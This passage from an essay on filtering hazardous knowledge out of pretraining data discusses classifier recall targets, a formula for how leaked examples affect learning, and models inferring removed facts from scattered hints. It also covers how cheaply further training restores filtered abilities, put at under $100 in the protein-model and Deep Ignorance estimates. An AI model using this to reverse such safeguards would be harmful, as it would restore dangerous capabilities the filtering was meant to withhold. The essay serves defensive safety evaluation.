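If the exposure results apply, a model would learn the technique thoroughly at 75% recall and fairly well at 92%. For a technique described in only 50 documents, 92% recall would leave about four. The same recall could therefore be enough for an obscure hazard but not for a well-documented one. A filter could also miss all 5,000 descriptions of the first technique with little effect on its overall recall.

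Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, expect larger models to need more accurate classifiers for the same protection, based partly on the experiments with planted documents. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend could reverse if much more capable models can learn from a handful of missed examples.

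Even a filter with perfect recall might not be enough, because a model might work out a hazardous fact from scattered hints after every document that states it is gone. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on thousands of statements of the distance between an unnamed city and other cities, all at least 2,000 km away. No statement identified the city, but the model could say that it was Paris and answer questions about its food. The ability was unreliable, though, especially in smaller models, and the training data contained about 5,000 observations of each city. Hints about a real hazard would probably be fewer and less tidy.

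Marosi and Antal tested perfect filtering by training chess models only on games in which nobody was ever in check. When these models first encountered a check, they ranked the move actually played above the other legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games. The filtered models were worse at telling legal replies from illegal ones, but they had still learned a great deal about a situation absent from their training data.

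### Can a developer borrow a percentage?

Marosi and Antal's results also show how recall might affect what a model learns. They trained models on different shares of the examples of a skill and compared models that were equally good at everything else. A filter with recall *R* leaves a share 1 − *R* of the examples. The odds that the filtered model responds correctly, divided by the odds for an unfiltered model, were then close to

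(1 − *R* + *τ*) / (1 + *τ*)

where *τ* measures how much the model learns about the skill from the rest of the training data, relative to the skill's own examples. In chess, *τ* fell from about 0.15 in weaker models to 0.015 in stronger ones. If an unfiltered model is right 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, and the formula gives these results for filtered models:

| Recall | Weaker model is right | Stronger model is right |
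|---|---:|---:|
| 75%, common in litigation | 76% | 70% |
| 92%, as in the invented example | 64% | 46% |
| 95%, common in medicine | 61% | 37% |
| 99%, Cochrane's target for its classifier | 56% | 18% |
| 100% | 54% | 12% |

Raising recall above 95% has little effect on the weaker model, because it learns so much from other text. In the stronger model, raising recall from 95% to 99% halves the share of correct responses. The right recall target therefore depends on the model and the skill, neither of which influenced the legal or medical targets.

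The table is only an illustration, since nobody has measured *τ* for hazardous biology. The formula accurately predicted the chess results and how well a 7-billion-parameter model learned countries' capitals. For five skills in other fields, its predicted odds were typically off by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2, and for a sixth by a factor of more than five. The formula also assumes that the filter misses examples at random.

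The recall target can also depend on the training method. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove. With ordinary filtering, the models' Spanish improved quickly even when only a little Spanish text got through. They then tried a method that lets text labelled as Spanish change only a few designated parts of the model, which they delete after training. Most of what the model learned from unlabelled Spanish also ended up in those parts. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 0.7% of the missed text. By this measure, labels with 80% recall worked as well as an ordinary filter with 99.9% recall. But the models were tiny, and the method makes training somewhat less efficient.

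No legal or medical percentage can therefore justify a filter's target. Both 75% and 95% became conventions among people who would otherwise have to read the remaining documents, and neither was based on measuring the effects of missed documents. The closest precedent is Cochrane's 99%, because it applies to a fixed classifier that discards documents unread. Cochrane's team set the recall target first, which is worth copying. But 99% reflects the risk of losing trials from a review, which differs from the risk that a model will learn from documents the filter misses.

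The advantage of borrowing a recall target from another field is that a developer couldn't choose one its filter already met. Setting a target in advance and showing it to an outside party would also prevent this, and that target could be chosen to fit the hazard. It would also be better to set a maximum number of documents left after filtering for each dangerous topic than one percentage for the whole collection, although verifying very small numbers by random sampling would be impractical. In the example, showing that no more than 1,000 hazardous documents remained in the never-flagged group would require reading 1.14 million documents.

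### Testing the trained model

Medical researchers have judged searches by whether missing publications change a review's results. *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* reports a simulation that removed one random publication from each review. Average recall was 92%, the same as in the filter example, and 95% of the pooled results did not change. With five publications removed, recall fell to 63%, and 76% of the results still did not change. The researchers had to recalculate the results to find out which ones changed, because recall does not show this.

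The equivalent for a filter is to test the trained model, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Glarou and Jaggi point out that any filtering rule is only a proxy for what the model will learn from the remaining text. Testing the model can also detect knowledge it learned by combining scattered hints.

A knowledge test alone isn't enough if outsiders can train the model further. Marosi and Antal tested whether the scores of models near the bottom on a withheld skill predicted how much data each would need to acquire it. The scores ranked pairs of models correctly 53% of the time, barely better than chance. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model after removing 97% of the text about the programming language Rust. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. Once the Rust text was restored to its training data, the filtered model closed half of that gap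 with 2.1% of the training the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed proteins that a public database labels as viral, so their filter probably missed far less than a text filter would. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting other proteins. Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost ability, which cost at most about $80 in computing for the largest model. The team estimates that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100.

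Those prices assume that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they expect data on real weapons to be harder to obtain. A filter might therefore still stop someone who can rent a computer but has no specialist knowledge. A developer already has the removed documents, and at this scale the computing for a retraining test costs less than an hour of an expert's time, so a developer that plans to release a model's weights has little excuse for skipping the test.

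The developer still needs a recall estimate before paying to train the full model, and it can use small trial models to relate that estimate to what the full model will learn. Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models with increasing amounts of Spanish to measure how much they learned from each amount. Marosi and Antal used models of up to 1 billion parameters to predict fairly accurately how withholding examples would delay six skills in larger models. The developer in the example could run similar tests with a harmless stand-in for the hazard, leaving 0%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the relevant documents in the training data of several small models. If the model with 1% learned almost nothing more than the model with none, but the model with 5% learned a lot, the developer would have its own evidence for aiming at 99% recall. It could then check the filter against that target before training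 the full model, and test the finished model with and without further training on the removed text.
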